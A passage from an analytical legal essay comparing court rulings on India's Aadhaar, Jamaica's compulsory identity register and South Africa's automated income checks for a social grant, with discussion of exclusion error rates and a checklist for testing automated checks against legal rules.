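Chandrachud disagreed most sharply with the majority on necessity. He held that the state had to show that less intrusive measures would not serve its purposes, and that it had failed to do so. It therefore did not matter that the petitioners could not name an alternative. One of his examples was a bar checking whether a customer is old enough to drink. The customer can prove this without revealing who they are, so a check that identifies them collects more information than the bar needs. By analogy, a ration shop has to check that a household is entitled to grain and has not yet collected it. That usually involves some proof of identity, but not necessarily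 a fingerprint matched against a central database.

At the balancing stage, Chandrachud gave much more weight than the majority to what the data might later reveal. Once many agencies record the same number, anyone with access to their databases can combine the records into a picture of a person's life. The majority relied on the databases being kept separate, but Chandrachud pointed out that the shared number connects them. He also found that no independent regulator supervised the authority that ran the scheme, so people whose data it misused had little prospect of a fair remedy.

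Chandrachud also rejected the idea of trading privacy for food, citing the 2017 privacy ruling, which had dismissed as dangerous "the refrain that the poor need no civil and political rights". On this view, privacy and welfare support each other, because people who can question officials are better placed to get their rations. He would have struck down the whole statute, also because the government had passed it as a money bill, a procedure for financial legislation that let it bypass the upper house.

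### Jamaica's compulsory register

Jamaica's Parliament passed its National Identification and Registration Act in late 2017. The Act required every citizen and ordinary resident to enrol in a national database and made refusal without a reasonable excuse a crime. Paying the penalty did not end the duty, so the state could prosecute the same person repeatedly. The biometric data listed in the Act included facial features, fingerprints, iris or retina scans, vein patterns, and palm, foot and toe prints. Public bodies had to ask for a person's number or card before providing goods or services.

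Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament, sued before the Act came into force. He supported a national identity system and objected only to parts of this one. The government replied that the case was premature because a data protection law and detailed regulations were still to come. Sykes rejected this argument, reasoning that a court must judge the law Parliament has passed, not the one it may pass later. In 2020, Kenyan judges instead let the Huduma Namba register go ahead on condition that proper rules came first.

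The state's evidence was a single affidavit, from an official in the prime minister's office who oversaw the project, with a policy paper attached. The official wrote that many school leavers could not prove their identity, and that crime and financial fraud would get worse without the Act as drafted. Sykes asked for numbers and found almost none. He doubted that many teenagers could have spent a decade in school without anyone being able to identify them. He added that the law had required banks to identify their customers for over twenty years.

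The policy paper's only substantial data came from a survey of 1,050 Jamaicans at home and abroad, which found that people viewed a national identity system favourably. The paper predicted that they would join. Sykes asked why the state then needed the criminal law to make people do something they apparently wanted to do. He also noted that nothing showed the sample was representative, so the survey was weak evidence for either side.

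The Act failed on necessity and balance. The government did not explain why a voluntary scheme would not work or whether it had considered any other way of encouraging enrolment. It also did not show that it needed all the data on the list. Sykes saw only two advantages in compulsion, faster enrolment and wider coverage, and neither justified taking fingerprints from everyone under threat of prosecution. He particularly criticised the rules on children, whose parents had to enrol them and who could never leave the register.

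Sykes found a separate violation of the right to equality. A Jamaican without the identification number could not use public services, but a visiting foreigner could show a passport. He saw no rational reason to accept the foreigner's passport but reject a Jamaican's other reliable documents.

The scheme would have failed even if enrolment had been voluntary, because its safeguards were also inadequate. Private bodies could access the database to verify someone's identity, and the Act did not require them to delete what they obtained. The maximum fine for misusing it was 500,000 Jamaican dollars, which Sykes thought a company might treat as a cost of doing business. No independent body audited the authority in charge. On this point he followed Chandrachud. Bar & Bench's *The Afterlife of the Aadhaar Dissent* reports that Justice David Batts also found the dissent more persuasive than the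 majority on proportionality, central databases and data protection. The third judge, Lisa Palmer Hamilton, wrote that unrestricted access by public and private bodies was unconstitutional, according to The Wire.

The court declared the whole Act void (Jamaica Observer, *Laws should be consistent with the constitution, PNP says of NIDS*, 2019) because the remaining sections were too closely tied to the unconstitutional ones to stand alone. Two years later, lawmakers made enrolment voluntary in *The National Identification and Registration Act 2021* (Parliament of Jamaica, 2021). The voluntary scheme may not achieve everything the first one promised, but its adoption undermines the claim that the country could not manage without compulsion.

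### Why the results differed

Sykes compared the two schemes at length. The table gives the main differences, with Aadhaar as the Indian majority left it.

| Feature | Aadhaar | Jamaica's 2017 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to join | Recipients of certain welfare benefits; taxpayers | Every citizen and ordinary resident |
| Cost of refusing | Possible loss of the benefit | Prosecution and loss of public services |
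| Personal details | Name, date of birth, gender, address | A much longer list, including numbers issued by other agencies |
| Bodies checking identity | No access to the database | Access to the database |
| Use for statistics | No record of a transaction's purpose | Data on people's economic and social activities |
| Children | Parental consent; a choice to leave on reaching adulthood | Compulsory, with no way to leave |

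Sykes overstated the contrast by repeatedly calling Aadhaar voluntary. A family that depends on subsidised grain cannot realistically refuse to enrol, and the Indian majority also upheld compulsory use for income tax. India did not, however, prosecute people for not enrolling.

India's judges had to derive privacy from a general right to life and liberty, whereas Jamaica's 2011 Charter of rights protects it expressly. Apart from the exceptions it lists, the Jamaican Charter allows limits on rights only if they are "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society", wording close to that of Canada's Charter. Sykes read this as an instruction to apply the Canadian test strictly, and he regretted that the Indian majority had been "more relaxed".

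The Privy Council's *Madhewoo v The State of Mauritius and another* (2016) suggests how much the burden of proof can matter. A citizen challenged a law that required people to give fingerprints for an identity card. Under the Mauritian constitution, the challenger had to prove that the law was not reasonably justifiable. Nobody showed whether the legislature had considered other ways of enforcing it, and the state won. The Mauritian courts did find that the rules on storing and accessing the fingerprints gave too little protection. Jamaica's government relied heavily on the ruling because the Privy Council is also Jamaica's highest court, but in Jamaica the same lack of evidence counted against the state.

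The differences in the schemes and the evidence probably mattered more than whether the court used the Indian or the Jamaican version of the test. The Indian majority refused to let the government link every bank account to Aadhaar without a convincing explanation, so it presumably would not have accepted a duty to enrol backed by criminal penalties based on one affidavit. It is harder to guess whether Sykes would have upheld Aadhaar. India had far better evidence, but he thought a biometric scheme needs an independent regulator, and Aadhaar lacked one.

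The Jamaican judges also had an easier decision because the Act was not yet in force, so striking it down took nothing away from anyone. In India, a great many people already received payments through Aadhaar, and a ruling against it would have meant rebuilding the system while they still depended on those payments. This difference is a good reason to bring challenges early, and it may help explain why the Indian majority was reluctant to press the government on alternatives, although the proportionality test does not formally take it into account.

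### Welfare against privacy

The case for the Indian majority begins with the theft of grain, which hurts the poorest members of a welfare scheme because they cannot buy what they failed to receive. They may well care more about a full ration than about a fingerprint record, and judges who will never need a ration card should be slow to tell them otherwise. Paper systems also exclude people, and a widely accepted identity document can help those who never had one. If the state collects little data and protects it well, the intrusion is small. An elected government is also arguably better placed than a court to choose how to deliver welfare.

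In response to the last argument, Sykes said that legislators are not experts either, and that they rely on advice the government can also put before a court. He added that judges already decide complicated disputes about medicine and patents on expert evidence.

The case for Chandrachud's dissent begins with the household's existing entitlement to the food. The fingerprint adds a condition that applies only to people who need the state's help, while those who can pay for groceries keep their privacy. Consent means little when the alternative is hunger, and Chandrachud cited the privacy campaigner Simon Davies for the point that governments test biometric systems most aggressively on welfare recipients because they can't resist. The harm may also grow, since records collected to stop ration fraud remain useful to officials for other purposes and a leak cannot be undone.

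The majority and the dissent both want people to be fed, but disagree about whether that requires giving up privacy. The answer depends on whether compulsory biometrics are necessary. If no other method could deliver grain reliably, the majority's balancing makes sense, and most people would probably accept the trade. If a smart card, a photograph or better auditing of shops would do nearly as well, the state is asking people to give up privacy for very little. The Indian government proved that losses were large, but not that it needed compulsory biometrics to reduce them. The dissent is therefore more convincing on the law, although its practical consequences would have been harder to manage.

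### Questions to answer in writing

An official planning a compulsory scheme should write down its justification before launch. The legal scholar Guy Davidov, whom Sykes quotes with approval, argues that a government that has properly considered people's rights will already have the evidence a court needs. These questions come from the points on which governments won or lost in the two cases.

On purpose:

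- What problem is the scheme meant to solve, how large is it, and who measured it?
- Does the law limit the data to that purpose, or could another agency use them for something else?

On connection:

- How much of the loss comes from people lying about their identity, and how much from theft by staff, short measures or mistakes about who qualifies?
- What did a trial with the actual recipients, on the actual equipment, find?

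On necessity:

- Which alternatives did officials consider, including voluntary enrolment, existing documents, cards without a central database and closer auditing?
- What evidence shows that each would fall short, and by how much?
- Why does the scheme need each item of data, and for how long?
- If refusal carries a penalty, why would encouragement not be enough?

On balance:

- Who is likely to be refused by mistake, and what will they lose?
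- What could someone learn about a person by combining these records with others that carry the same number?
- Which body outside the agency can inspect the system, punish misuse and order deletion?
- How can a person leave the scheme, and how can someone enrolled as a child do so on reaching adulthood?

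## Whether the automated check matches the legal rule

A scheme can pass the proportionality test and still refuse people who qualify, because the software may apply a different rule from the one in the law. Eligibility rules use words such as "income" that take some judgment to apply. A program needs something it can look up or add up, so officials choose a proxy, a measurable fact used in place of the legal one. If the proxy doesn't match the rule, the software can make unlawful decisions even when it works as designed.

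The fullest ruling on this problem is the High Court of South Africa's January 2025 judgment on the R370-a-month Social Relief of Distress grant. Judge Twala held that both automated income checks used for the grant were unlawful. The judgment is under appeal.

### How the grant came to depend on bank deposits

When the grant began in May 2020, it was for adults with no job and no income, and the rules let them apply electronically or by other means. According to Twala, the rules tightened in April 2022, when the Minister of Social Development moved the grant from disaster law to the Social Assistance Act, which governs the permanent grants. The new regulations no longer required applicants to be unemployed, but cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and made the online form the only way to apply. Applications fell from more than 15.8 million in March to just over 8.1 million in April, and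 approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The government did not dispute that the stricter criteria caused the drop. Because several rules changed at once, the figures can't show how much each change contributed.

Black Sash, a civil society organisation, sued over the new limit in June 2022. The government settled and raised the limit to R624, which was then the food poverty line, the official monthly amount a person needs to buy enough food. The limit has not changed since, but the line had risen to R855 by June 2026, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026). The institute and the community group #PayTheGrants brought the case that Twala decided. They sued in July 2023 after raising the system's faults with officials for two years, according to their lawyers' case page, SERI's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister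 for Social Development*.

When Judge Twala heard the case in October 2024, the online form asked applicants how they usually obtained basic necessities and how much money they had received the previous month, including gifts and donations. The South African Social Security Agency then ran its database and bank checks. Applicants it refused could appeal online to a tribunal within 90 days, but could not submit information missing from the original application.

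The agency added the bank check because its other sources were poor. *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* (May, 2026) draws on an interview with Brenton van Vrede, the agency's manager of grants operations, who said the state's records were out of date, the tax data by as much as 18 months, and admitted that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded". The agency first used bank data to reconsider people it had already refused, then made it part of the standard assessment. It sends the banks a file of names, each bank adds up all the money that came into each person's account, and the agency learns whether the total is above R624. When the bank's result conflicted with a government database, the bank's result prevailed.

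The total of a month's deposits is a poor measure of income, though Van Vrede may well be right about the arithmetic. He thought errors unlikely because the program only adds up deposits.

### Any deposit counted as income

Under the regulations, a person qualified if they had "insufficient means", which meant not receiving "income or financial support" above R624 a month. The regulations did not define either term, and the agency treated every deposit as one or the other.

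Suppose a woman with no earnings receives R700 from her sister to repair a leaking roof. The bank's total of R700 is over the limit, so she loses that month's R370 grant. If her sister had sent R600, she would have stayed under the limit and finished the month with R970. The extra R100 therefore leaves her R270 worse off. At the appeal hearing, the organisations' counsel, Jason Brickhill, called this a perverse incentive for people to starve in order to qualify (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

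Twala instead held that income means money that comes in regularly from work, a business or investments. Financial support means other regular money that benefits the recipient and is theirs by legal right. On this reading the woman has neither, so she qualifies. The table applies both approaches to some other cases. Twala did not rule on these examples, so the last column follows the wording of the orders.

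| Money in one month | Bank check | Twala's reading |
|---|---|---|
| R700 held for a neighbour | Refuse | Pay; the money does not benefit the applicant |
| R500 from regular odd jobs and a R200 gift | Refuse | Pay; income is only R500 |
| R700 in regular child maintenance | Refuse | Probably pay; the money is for the child |
| R700 a month from a generous friend | Refuse | Pay; the friend has no duty to give it |
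| R700 in regular wages, paid in cash | Pay | Refuse; income is over the limit |

The check refuses people who are entitled to the grant, and it can approve people who are not, because it misses cash wages that never pass through a bank.

Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, was one of the 79 people who gave sworn statements. May reports that Sibya received the grant from March 2021 until January 2023, when the agency refused it because the bank check had found additional income. The only other money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

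The check may also have undone a decision by the minister, who extended the grant in August 2021 to unemployed caregivers who receive the child support grant. GroundUp's *Court bid to declare social grant regulations unconstitutional* reports the organisations' argument that the agency was counting the child support grant as income, which pushed many caregivers over the income limit.

### Why the judge chose the narrower meaning

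South African judges interpret a rule by considering its words, context and purpose together, and where the words allow, they must prefer the meaning that best promotes the Bill of Rights. Twala reasoned that the rule exists to separate people who regularly receive enough to live on from people who do not. A single deposit is weak evidence of which group someone belongs to. He added that section 27 of the constitution places the duty to provide social assistance on the state, so help from a relative does not remove that duty.

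The government objected to relying on the dictionary meaning of income, which leaves out one-off payments and charity. It argued that ignoring large gifts and loans would produce absurd results and cost up to R60 billion a year. Twala gives this figure in one place as an increase and in another as a total. It makes more sense as a total, because R60 billion would pay about 13.5 million people R370 a month for a year. If those people were added to the roughly 8 million who already receive the grant, the number would exceed the government's estimate of 18.3 million eligible people. Twala dismissed the costing as speculative and held that the agency's reading was meant to save money by turning away people who deserved the grant.

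The judge did not really answer the point about large gifts. Under his definitions, a friend could send someone R5,000 every month without affecting the grant, because the recipient has no legal right to the money. The organisations wanted to require a legal right so that nobody would have to depend on charity that can stop at any time. Still, it is hard to believe that the regulations were meant to ignore regular support on that scale. An appeal court could fix this by counting all regular money meant for the applicant's own use, whether or not anyone owes it, while still excluding one-off gifts and money held for others.

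Twala's definitions also don't specify how long a period the agency should look at. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023) gives the example of a woman who earns more than R624 in one month and nothing in the next two. Her average is below the limit, but she fails a monthly check in the first month. Twala agreed that the check produced errors, but he did not say in his reasoning or orders whether the agency should use an average.

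The organisations lost on one point, their request that the court remove the two questions about money from the form. They argued that the questions asked for irrelevant information. Twala saw nothing wrong with them, because the agency needs to ask how people live to find out whether they have income. Some of the money people report will not count, and the agency must then leave it out. An agency may therefore collect more information than the rule covers, provided that it applies the rule before it decides.

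### Records that applicants could not correct

The database checks had a different fault. Having a job or drawing unemployment insurance does bear on a person's income, but the records were often wrong. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because people stayed listed after losing a job or finishing their studies. The agency refused people whose names appeared without first finding out why they were listed.

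The government replied that applicants should keep their own details up to date. Twala called this "absurd", since the government owns the databases and is responsible for maintaining them. It is also impractical, because a person who has lost a job usually depends on the former employer to report it, and van Vrede himself said that employers did not always do so.

The agency's counsel, Herman van Eeden, made a milder version of the argument on appeal. Roberts reports him explaining that the agency tells people why it refused them so they can correct the record and then appeal. That would help someone whose record has a simple mistake and whose employer cooperates. But the agency checks again every month, so an uncorrected record can lead to repeated refusals.

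The appeal tribunal could not correct these errors while the rules barred new evidence. Sibya, for example, could not have sent it proof of what the R1,000 was for. Without an explanation of the deposits, the tribunal could do little except confirm the bank's total. The synopsis reports that fewer than 1% of appeals succeeded between July and October 2022. More than a million appeals every month came from people refused for having too much money, and all of them failed.

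The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow and offered to widen it. Treasury then argued that a wider appeal would also fix the other faults. Twala disagreed because an appeal takes too long for someone who needs the money for food.

### Checks that cut spending

Twala accepted that a grant of this size needs protection against fraud and waste. A government may choose how to provide it, because the usual test of rationality requires only that the method be connected to its purpose, and a judge may not strike a method down merely because a better one exists. But a method that excludes the people the grant is meant for works against its purpose and can fail the test. The state must also be able to explain a policy on social rights, including what it investigated and which alternatives it considered. Twala found that the government had explained very little, even after filing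 extra evidence.

Twala also held that the online-only rule and both income checks served the ulterior purpose of reducing the number of people receiving the grant. The organisations said the department had openly admitted designing the barriers to stay within its budget. Treasury denied any improper purpose and said the checks only removed people who did not qualify. Twala relied mainly on the government's continued use of methods it knew to be inaccurate.

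That is reasonable evidence of indifference but weaker evidence of a plan, since officials may have kept a bad check because replacing it was hard. An appeal court could therefore reject the finding about motive and still hold that the checks were unlawful because they excluded people the regulations covered.

The budget figures show the pressure on officials. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible, but according to Twala it budgeted for only 10.5 million. The organisations say it budgeted for 8 million in 2024/25. The two budget figures probably come from different years. Treasury had earlier allocated R44 billion, enough to pay R350 a month to about 10.5 million people, and it allocated R33.6 billion for 2024/25, enough to pay R370 a month to about 7.6 million.

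The regulations also let the agency stop paying approved applicants once the year's money ran out. Treasury argued that this had never happened and that the budget had even been underspent. Twala answered that the money lasted only because the barriers kept eligible people out. Treasury could then cite the low uptake to justify a smaller budget the following year.

According to GroundUp, Brickhill argued on appeal that a government that wants fewer recipients should change the eligibility criteria openly. This seems right regardless of anyone's motives. Ministers have to publish and defend a lower income limit, and voters can object to it. If the software applies a stricter test than the published one, hardly anyone outside the agency will know.

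### What the judge ordered

Twala changed some of the regulations by reading in, a remedy in which a court adds words to a rule to make it lawful. In one place he deleted a word.

| Rule or practice | Before | Twala's order |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, regulation 3(2) | Only "on the electronic platform" | Adds "or at the offices of the Agency" |
| Income and financial support, regulation 1 | No definition | Gives each a narrow meaning |
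| Database and bank checks, regulation 2(3)(c) | Both allowed | Both invalid |
| Appeals, regulation 6(c) | People "may not" submit new evidence | Deletes "not" |
| Budget cap, regulation 5(3)(a) | Payment only while funds last | Invalid |
| Amounts, regulations 2(5) and 5(1) | R624 limit, R370 grant | Invalid; the minister must plan to raise both |
| Approved people left unpaid | 10% to 15% each month | Unlawful; the agency must plan a solution |

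The government had four months to deliver each plan to the court. It had asked for about two years, which Twala thought far too long for people who do not know where their next meal will come from.

The order on the bank check is more drastic than it had to be. The organisations had asked, as an alternative, that the check stay in the regulations but that the agency ignore its results until it had fixed four faults. The check could not recognise payments that were neither income nor support, recorded income where none had arrived, counted the same money twice as it moved within a household, and ignored changes in earnings from month to month. The agency would have had six months to report on its progress.

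Twala instead struck down the bank check altogether, along with the database checks, and did not explain why he preferred the wider order. His order would leave the agency with only the applicant's own declaration and the questionnaire. Treasury exaggerated when it warned that without a bank check the grant would in effect go to everyone, but its underlying concern is fair. The narrower order would have fitted Twala's reasoning better, because he had agreed that a grant on this scale needs safeguards.

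The order on in-person applications is easier to defend. The other social grants already allow them, and the government could not explain why this one should be different. It suggested that people in rural areas could borrow a smartphone from a friend, a relative or their chief. In its appeal papers, according to allAfrica, the department argued that complaints on the social network X showed there was no barrier to getting online, but only people who were already online could have posted those complaints.

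### The appeal

GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (2025) reports that the government's lawyer told members of parliament in March 2025 that the ruling was "flawed". When the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026, Gilbert Marcus, for Treasury, said that Treasury also wants to help more people, but that a government can spend only what it raises in tax. He argued that under the separation of powers, the executive must choose between the grant and other priorities. GroundUp reports that he estimated the changes would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, while Roberts puts the upper figure at R109 billion. Brickhill replied that Treasury had shown the court the largest possible sums without context. The R20 increase in 2024 cost about R2 billion, less than 1% of spending on social grants at the time, and the organisations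 wanted increases of roughly that size.

The range in Treasury's estimate depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise, so it is an argument against the orders on amounts and is much less relevant to whether a burial contribution is income. The judges could soften those orders out of respect for the executive and still uphold Twala's reading of the rule. Correcting the definition would also cost money, but the state would be paying people who were already entitled to the grant under its own regulations.

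Van Eeden argued that the system must stay automated because it handles about 15 million people and replacing it with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". He said that if the court changed the method of checking, payments would stop while the agency redesigned the programme. Brickhill answered that the online system could continue, existing recipients would not have to reapply, and the order would only give a minority of new applicants the option of applying in person.

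Brickhill's answer deals well with the application form but less well with the income checks, which the orders would remove for everyone. The agency would need a replacement, but officials would not have to read 15 million bank statements. Software could go on approving people whose deposits are under the limit, and the agency could ask the rest to explain the money before refusing them. That would still be a lot of work, given the million or more appeals a month in 2022. Asking a short online question about each large deposit and auditing a random sample of the answers would probably make it manageable. None of the parties appears to have proposed such a design to the court.

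The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, joined the appeal as a friend of the court, an outsider whom judges allow to assist them. Gaertner's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* sets out the Center's argument that automation without safeguards can unfairly exclude people living in poverty. At the hearing, the Center's counsel also argued that a decision is still subject to legal scrutiny when a machine produces it. The appeal ruling could therefore matter for other automated systems.

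The court has not yet ruled. Damons reports that the government has extended the grant until March 2028 and hopes to send a permanent replacement to Cabinet by the end of March 2027, if the ruling does not require further changes.

The bank check has meanwhile spread to other grants. May found contracts with six banks, running to July 2027, that also cover the grants for children, disabled people, older people and war veterans. The banks check those recipients every six months. The Institute for Economic Justice says Treasury used budget conditions to press the agency into this. If the appeal fails, the agency may have to correct the same mistake in several grants.

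### How to test a check against the rule

An official, auditor or lawyer can look for this kind of mismatch without seeing the program's code. The steps below are based on the faults in the South African case.

1. Break the legal rule into separate questions. For this grant they are which kinds of money count, who benefits from the money, how regular it must be, over what period, and what the limit is.
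2. Next to each question, write down the data the software uses to answer it. The bank total covers only the limit and the period, so the other questions go unanswered.
3. Make up cases in which the rule and the data might disagree, and run them through the live system. The four faults that the organisations listed are a good start. Add a cash wage, so that the test also finds people whom the software wrongly approves.
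4. Compare the age of each record with the period the decision covers, and find out who can correct it. If the applicant can't, the agency should ask before counting the record against them.
5. Take a random sample of real approvals and refusals, ask the people concerned to explain the doubtful entries, and have someone who knows the law decide each case again without seeing the software's answer.
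6. For every mismatch, change the software, ask the person before refusing, or have the minister change the rule publicly.
7. Follow a wrongly refused case through the appeal. The person must be able to submit the missing fact, and the tribunal must be able to act on it.
8. Read the budget papers for the system. Savings should come from people who do not qualify, so a forecast with no estimate of how many such people there are deserves suspicion.
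9. Repeat the test when the rule, the limit or the data changes, and before using the same check for another benefit. A bank total that suits one grant may be wrong for a pension with a different income rule.

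## Counting people wrongly refused

Even a check that fits the legal rule will refuse some people by mistake. The exclusion error rate is the share of entitled people whom a system turns away. Agencies seldom measure it. They usually give courts a technical figure, such as how often a scanner recognises a fingerprint, leaving judges to work out how many people went without food or money. The majority in the Aadhaar case relied on a figure that nobody had defined.

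### The 0.232% failure rate

The authority that runs Aadhaar claimed that its biometrics were 99.76% accurate. The petitioners accepted this for the sake of argument and replied that a failure rate of 0.232% would still affect 2.76 million people. The majority in the Supreme Court of India reasoned that if it ended the scheme because of the 0.232%, the other 99.76% would suffer.

The figures are slightly inconsistent. The two percentages add up to just under 100%, and 0.232% of the 1.1 billion people mentioned in the judgment is about 2.55 million, not 2.76 million. The majority also never explained what the 0.232% measures. It might be the share of attempts that fail, the share of people whose fingerprints never match, or the error rate of the separate search for duplicates when someone enrols. The petitioners multiplied it by the population, so they treated it as a share of people. The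 Hindu's *Aadhaar gets thumbs up from Supreme Court* (2018) reported that the system was accurate 99.76% of the time, which treats it as a share of attempts.

The failure rate can differ greatly depending on whether one counts attempts or people. The Quint (2018) reported that nearly one in five of the 26 logged attempts to authenticate Ajay Bhushan Pandey, then the authority's chief executive, had failed over about five months. But the system can recognise Pandey, so the failure rate counted by people is zero.

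For food rations, the household is a better unit to count than the individual, because any member named on the card can authenticate for the rest. If two members each fail 6% of the time, independently of each other, both will fail on the same day only 0.36% of the time. But a widow who lives alone has nobody else to send, and a network outage stops every member at once.

The count also depends on the period measured. If 0.232% of cardholders fail in a given month and each loses that month's grain, about 2,320 in every million go without each month, or some 27,800 lost rations a year. If failures happen at random, the chance of getting through all twelve months is 0.99768^12, or about 97.3%. Roughly 2.7% of people then fail at least once in the year, and nearly all of them lose a single ration. If the same people fail every time, only 0.232% are affected, but they get no grain all year.

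A monthly rate can't show whether the same households are refused each month or different ones. Both probably happen, since a network fault can affect anyone in a village, while a worn fingertip will still be worn next month. An agency could find out by following the same households for a year.

### What the authority had told the judges

The majority had better figures in its own judgment. Some 320 pages earlier, it had reproduced the authority's answers to questions from the petitioners' lawyers. About 616 million people had tried to authenticate by fingerprint and 37 million of them had failed, a rate of 6.00%. For iris scans the rate was 8.54%. The fingerprint rate is about 26 times the one the majority used. However, the authority did not give the period the figures covered or explain whether someone who failed once and succeeded later counted as a failure.

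The Supreme Court of India also had the results of a March 2012 fingerprint study from a rural setting. Researchers could match the prints of 98.13% of people. Using each person's best finger gave 96.5% accuracy, and using two fingers gave 99.3%. Even the best result implies a failure rate of 0.7%, three times the majority's figure, and the researchers presumably had better equipment and more patience than the staff of a busy ration shop.

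Slide 42 of the presentation Pandey gave the court in March 2018 showed an 88% success rate for authentication in government services, down from 96.4% in 2013, according to The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time* (2018). The authority counted a success even if several attempts had failed earlier the same day, so the 12% failure rate probably leaves out many people who got through only after repeated tries. Pandey admitted that the authority had no data on how many people were denied a service after authentication failed. The authority argued that failure need not mean refusal, because agencies must offer alternatives, but without that data it could not show how often they did.

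The majority suggested that some of the failures might have happened outside welfare, which would make 0.232% too high for benefits. The slide shows government services doing worse than private ones, which suggests the figure is too low. ThePrint's *Aadhaar authentication failure in Supreme Court is a fake issue* puts the success rate for telecom companies at 97%. It argues that the gap between them and government services comes from how some states ran their services, not from the technology, because phone companies were using the same platform.

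That argument about who should fix the problem is reasonable, but it does not help a household that was refused grain, and it may be incomplete. The Indian School of Business's *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* found that about 92% of the failures in that state's ration system were biometric mismatches. The authority's error codes did not show whether a dirty scanner, a poor image or something else caused them.

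| Failure rate | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.232% | The majority did not explain | Unit, period and place |
| 1.87% | People whose prints could not be matched in the 2012 study | Conditions in a real shop |
| 6.00% | People who tried fingerprints and failed | Period, and any later success |
| 12% | Authentications for government services, 2018 | How many people were then refused |

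None of these is an exclusion error rate. The choice between them still matters, because UIDAI (2026), the identity authority, reports about 90 million authentications a day, 71% of them biometric. A failure rate of 0.232% would mean about 148,000 biometric failures a day, and 12% would mean about 7.7 million. Both rates are old and the authentication total covers much more than welfare, so the real number could be quite different.

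### The dissent's figures and later fieldwork

Justice Chandrachud, dissenting in the Supreme Court of India, used much higher figures. The government's Economic Survey for 2016–17 cited estimated failure rates of 49% in Jharkhand, 37% in Rajasthan, 6% in Gujarat and 5% in one district of Andhra Pradesh. A parliamentary committee warned in 2011 that biometrics might fail for as many as 15% of people, because so many Indians do manual work.

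He also cited field studies. Andhra Pradesh commissioned one after 22% of its ration beneficiaries did not collect their grain in May 2015. It covered five shops in three districts and found that half the beneficiaries there could not get their rations because of technical faults, badly trained shopkeepers and mismatched records. In a survey of 80 households in Hyderabad, about 10% had lost their rations when some part of the system failed.

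The majority set such research aside as "disputed question of facts", because the government contested it and nobody had tested it in court. The published judgment still contains a drafting note, "TO DICTATE FURTHER", with a reminder about studies on exclusion. The majority was right that five shops cannot represent a country, but in the same passage it accepted the authority's untested 99.76%, and the Economic Survey was an official document. The computer scientist Banerjee writes in *A Judgment Without Aadhaar* (2018) that the hearings did not inspire confidence in the court's ability to deal with technological questions.

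Chandrachud also went beyond the evidence when he concluded from the Survey that millions of eligible people had been excluded. The Survey reported failed authentications, and some of those people will have succeeded with another finger, another relative or a code sent to a phone. His figures are more useful for comparing places. The failure rate was 5% in one district and 49% in a whole state, so a national average is almost no use to a judge who wants to know whether people in Jharkhand can get food.

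More recent fieldwork suggests that the logs miss a good deal. Mudliar found that people in rural Rajasthan whose prints failed three times had to wait several hours, sometimes a day, before trying again. Some made repeated trips because the server was down, and lost a day's wages each time. If they eventually succeeded, the system recorded a success. If the machine could not connect, the authority presumably received no request, so the visit would not appear in its failure rate either.

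The official position on who is most affected has also changed. In 2018 the authority told the court that there was no conclusive evidence linking failure to age, apart from slightly higher fingerprint failure rates among people over 70. In a later answer to the Parliament of India, the government accepted that older people and manual labourers often have trouble with fingerprints, and recommended face authentication for them.

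### The Jharkhand trial

Researchers need a comparison group, not just a failure rate, to tell whether people would have been better off without fingerprint authentication. Jharkhand provided one by introducing the requirement in a random order across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million ration beneficiaries. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) compared places that had the requirement with similar places that did not have it yet. They measured leakage, the grain that never reaches a household, by subtracting the amount households reported receiving from the amount the government had sent.

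Authentication alone did not reduce leakage. The average household received about as much as before, with slightly more trouble, but households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less. A court that looked only at the average would have missed this loss.

In 2017 the state began using the machines' records to estimate how much grain each dealer should still have, and cut new deliveries to match. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount households received. Dealers who had already sold their stock elsewhere presumably passed part of the cut on to their customers. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the whole period of reform. The state has under 3% of India's population, while the petitioners' figure of 2.76 million covered the whole country.

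The state had also been cancelling ration cards that it said belonged to fictitious households. The Wire reports that, in a sample survey by the same economists, close to 88% of the cards cancelled between 2016 and 2018 belonged to genuine households. Counting every cancelled card as money saved from fraud would therefore greatly overstate the savings.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply published in Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues accused the researchers of overstating the benefits. They objected that public summaries of the study gave the impression that an experiment had shown authentication reduced leakage. They are right about the randomised part of the study, which found no reduction. Leakage fell later, when deliveries were cut, but there was no randomised comparison group for the cuts. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation,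 and the timing does make the cuts a likely cause of the fall.

The results appeared after the 2018 judgment, so the judges could not have used them, but they weaken the majority's assumption that without Aadhaar, welfare would return to its old level of theft. The fingerprint check did not stop the theft by itself. A record of each sale, which the state could compare with its deliveries, seems to have helped. In the government's favour, the fingerprint machines also produced that record. But the state could have kept giving households their full ration while it investigated the dealers.

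### The South African estimate

In the South African grant case, the organisations that sued cited a report of 4 October 2021 by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit. It suggested that the system was wrongly refusing 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. Judge Twala of the High Court recorded the figure as part of the applicants' argument but did not adopt it as a finding.

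The researchers inferred the 35% figure from the age of the unemployment records, which still listed people as employed after they had lost their jobs, and from how often South Africans move in and out of work. For the figure to be right, about a third of eligible people must have appeared in the old records as having a job or some other income.

This inference is plausible but weaker evidence than visiting people who had been refused. It also describes the system before the rules changed in April 2022, so it can't measure the current system's errors. At the appeal hearing in August 2026, the organisations put the database error rate at 33%, according to allAfrica. That is close to the 2021 figure, but an agency with records of millions of refusals should be able to produce a more recent estimate.

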